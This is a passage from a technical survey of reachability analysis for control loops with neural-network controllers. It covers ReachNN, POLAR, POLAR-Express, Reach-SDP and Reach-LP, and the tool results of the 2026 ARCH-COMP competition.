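This limit is never below the true error, but it can be well above it. For a single ReLU on [−2, 2] at degree 2, the limit is 1.41 and the true error is 0.5. With two state variables, L = 10 and a box of side 0.1, using the limit to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 would require degree 5,000 in each variable.

ReachNN therefore usually measures the error instead. It cuts the box into p₁ × … × p_m cells and compares the polynomial P with the controller f at each cell's centre cₖ. The error bound is

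L · √(Σ((uⱼ − lⱼ)/pⱼ)²) + max |P(cₖ) − f(cₖ)|.

The square root is the length of a cell's diagonal, so the first term accounts for points between the centres. To keep that term below δ, each side of the box must be divided into about L(uⱼ − lⱼ)√m/δ cells. With the same L and box side and δ = 0.01, this requires about 20,000 samples for two state variables, 1.6 billion for four and 2 × 10¹⁴ for six.

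The proof of this bound assumes that P has the same Lipschitz constant as f, which is true in one variable but can fail in several. The function min(1, √(x₁² + x₂²)) has Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit square, but its degree-1 Bernstein polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which has slope √2 at the origin. Each partial derivative of P is at most L, so the Lipschitz constant of P is at most √m·L. Multiplying the first term by (1 + √m)/2 therefore gives a valid proof, but makes that term 50% larger for four variables.

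On one test system, interval bounds became useless before step 25, while ReachNN proved that the system reaches its target at step 35. In all, Huang and colleagues proved that 16 of 24 combinations of system and controller reach their targets. These proofs took from about two minutes to almost three hours. On the ReLU controllers, the older tool Sherlock needed at most 139 seconds.

The Lipschitz constant matters as much as the dimension. For a pendulum on a cart, one controller had a computed constant of 874.5, and ReachNN's bounds became too loose by the tenth of 25 steps. A shallower network was trained to imitate that controller, with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. Its constant was 14.7, and its reachable sets were much tighter. As with other surrogates, the proof covers only the new network.

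### POLAR: one neuron at a time

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, avoid sampling the whole state space. POLAR propagates Taylor models through the network layer by layer:

1. It computes a Taylor model of each pre-activation from those of the previous layer.
2. It encloses the pre-activation's range in an interval.
3. It approximates the activation on that interval by a polynomial in one variable, with its own remainder.
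4. It substitutes the Taylor model from step 1 into this polynomial and discards terms above the chosen degree.

The number of samples per neuron no longer depends on the number of state variables. The error bound for a sampled activation has the same form as ReachNN's, but the argument about Lipschitz constants holds here because there is only one variable.

For smooth activations, POLAR computes a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps whichever gives the smaller remainder after step 4. The polynomial that approximates the activation more closely can still give the larger remainder, because a steeper polynomial magnifies the remainder it receives. For ReLU, which has no Taylor expansion at its kink, POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials.

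POLAR's other main technique, symbolic remainders, counters the wrapping effect inside the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming remainder by a matrix. POLAR stores the original interval alongside the product of the matrices so far. It applies that product to the interval only at the end, rather than enclosing the result in a box at every layer. With this method, computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

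Huang and colleagues measured what each technique contributes on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid controller with three layers of 64 neurons. The table gives the width of the remainder for the altitude after 50 steps.

| Initial half-width, degree | Plain Taylor models | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, degree 3 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 | 0.000065 | 0.000065 |
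| 0.1, degree 2 | failed | 0.010 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2, degree 4 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4, degree 4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Most of the improvement comes from symbolic remainders. When POLAR uses both techniques, it chooses the Bernstein polynomial for fewer than 5% of the neurons, and for none in the first row. But these few choices can determine whether the computation finishes, as in the last row. The experiment doesn't cover ReLU controllers, for which plain Taylor models can't be used.

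### POLAR-Express and its comparisons

POLAR-Express adds parallel computation and a tighter enclosure of the ReLU. The general method samples the error and adds it on both sides of the polynomial. For a ReLU on [−2, 2] at degree 2, with 100 samples, this gives an enclosure of width 1.06. POLAR-Express instead uses BERN-NN's two curves, the Bernstein polynomial B(z) and its shifted copy B(z) − B(0), and writes them as the Taylor model

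B(z) − B(0)/2 + [−B(0)/2, B(0)/2].

This enclosure has width B(0) = 0.5 and needs no error samples. A comparison of BERN-NN with POLAR therefore depends heavily on which version of POLAR is used. The revised POLAR paper includes this enclosure and dates it to the team's 2022 competition entry.

All four tools based on Bernstein polynomials have been run on the same benchmark, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight. The system has four state variables and a controller with three layers of 20 neurons. The table gives the time in seconds to prove that the cart reaches its target.

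| Tool | ReLU controller | Sigmoid controller |
|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 7,842 | not proved |
| ReachNN* (its successor, on a GPU) | 1,130 | 13,350 |
| POLAR | 19 | 30 |
| POLAR-Express, single thread | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The speedup from ReachNN* to POLAR comes largely from the new method. The speedup from POLAR to POLAR-Express is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues state that single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR on controllers without ReLUs, yet the time for the sigmoid controller fell by a factor of 40. Both papers describe similar laptop-class processors, so different settings probably explain most of that gain. On the quadrotor, the time fell only from 1,271 to 1,007 seconds.

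Wang and colleagues also compared seven tools on 29 combinations of system and controller. POLAR-Express settled all 29. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes (zonotopes that also allow products of their parameters), settled 25, but its computed sets for the quadrotor did not contain the simulated trajectories, so either CORA or its setup had an error. JuliaReach, which combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the system, settled 18.

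α,β-CROWN left 27 of the 29 undecided, although it leads the competitions on single networks. In this test it passed only an interval for the command to Flow*, a tool that computes Taylor models for differential equations. The link between state and command was therefore lost at every step, however tight the interval was. The loose sets also slowed the later steps, so the runs took minutes where POLAR-Express took seconds.

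### Semidefinite programs for linear dynamics

Reach-SDP, the method of Hu and colleagues, applies to systems with linear dynamics, x → Ax + Bu + c, where the network computes the command u = f(x). DeepSDP's vector (x, y, 1) contains the state and the neuron values, so the next state is a linear function of this vector. A semidefinite program can therefore bound aᵀ(Ax + Bf(x) + c) in any direction a, using the same quadratic constraints as for a single network. The bound takes into account how the command depends on the state within each step.

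Between steps, Reach-SDP keeps only a polytope or an ellipsoid, so the wrapping effect can return. In the double-integrator example, a box stays the same size at every step. Adding two facets that limit 2p + v removes the problem, because 2p + v is zero after the first step. But the user has to know which directions to add.

Real actuators have limits, and Reach-SDP builds them into the network. Two extra ReLU layers clip a command u to the interval [a, b]:

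b − max(0, b − a − max(0, u − a)).

If u is below a, the inner maximum is 0 and the result is a. Between the limits the result is u, and above b it is b. The formula is exact, so the existing ReLU constraints cover the clipping. In the example, the command can reach 2.5 in magnitude, so a limit of 1 would make the loop nonlinear, and it could take longer to come to rest.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated Reach-SDP on a double integrator and on a quadrotor. The quadrotor's network imitates a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each reading. They certified that the quadrotor reaches its goal in a finite number of steps and satisfies its constraints on the way.

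Everett, Habibi and How (2021) proposed an alternative, Reach-LP, in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. It bounds the command between two linear functions of the state, as CROWN does, and substitutes them into the dynamics. Bounding the next state in one direction is then a linear program over the current set. Applied to the whole initial set at once, Reach-LP is looser than Reach-SDP but much faster. When Everett and colleagues split the initial set into cells and analysed each one separately, Reach-LP had about a tenth of Reach-SDP's excess and took half the time.

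Splitting tightens linear bounds because it can leave a ReLU either active or inactive throughout a cell. In the one-dimensional loop, cutting the interval at zero does this for every ReLU, and even the worst slope in the earlier table then gives the exact factor of 0.5. Splitting could tighten Reach-SDP too, but each cell would need its own semidefinite programs. The advantage of Reach-LP is greatest with few state variables, because cutting every side in four makes 16 cells for a double integrator, which has two state variables, but 4,096 for a system with six.

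### The 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP competition tests tools on closed loops each year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results for four tools on 12 benchmarks with 23 instances, all run on the same type of server. CROWN-Reach found a proof or a counterexample for 21 instances, CORA for 20 and JuliaReach for 15. Results for the fourth tool, immrax, cover six instances. The table gives times in seconds for the main proofs.

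| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Cart with rotating weight, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved |
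| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | undecided |

Sasaki and colleagues decline to rank the tools, but on these results CROWN-Reach and CORA did best among those entered. CROWN-Reach settles the most instances, and CORA is about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor. JuliaReach is often the fastest on easy benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' test made it look much slower than it is in repeated use, because the 19.5 seconds they measured on the sigmoid cart included the first run's start-up time.

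None of the four tool descriptions mentions Bernstein polynomials or semidefinite programming. POLAR-Express, which led the 2023 comparison, did not take part, so it has not been compared with CROWN-Reach or the current version of CORA.

A comparison with CROWN-Reach also explains why α,β-CROWN did poorly in 2023. Both tools come from the same line of work and use Flow*, but CROWN-Reach inserts CROWN's linear bounds into the Taylor models, whereas α,β-CROWN passed on an interval. CROWN-Reach also splits the initial set, into 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor. Everett and colleagues proposed this combination of linear bounds and splitting, and CROWN-Reach extends it to nonlinear dynamics.

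The choice of controller can matter more than the choice of verification tool. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained conventionally and one trained on sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained controller 180 times as fast as the conventional one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for the set-trained controller and 640 for the conventional one.

Some of the 23 results prove less than their names suggest. Eight concern a collision-avoidance system whose pilot may choose among several accelerations, but the tools fixed the choice in advance to the middle or the worst value at each step. The tool immrax assumes that the controller updates continuously instead of holding each command. The other three tools proved the original single pendulum safe, but the pendulum violates its requirement under immrax's assumption, so a proof for one version of the loop does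 not carry over to the other.

Two benchmarks remain open. In one, a controller balances a pole on a cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Errors can accumulate over these 500 steps, and CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension. In the other, a docking spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The margin is also small from the start. At the nearest initial position, the fastest initial state has a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so an outer bound that overstates this speed by 2% cannot prove safety.

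The controllers in these benchmarks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers handle in isolation. The quadrotor results show that the difficulty grows quickly with the size of the initial set. JuliaReach could not verify the full set, in which six variables range over ±0.4, but it verified one a hundredth as wide in ten seconds.
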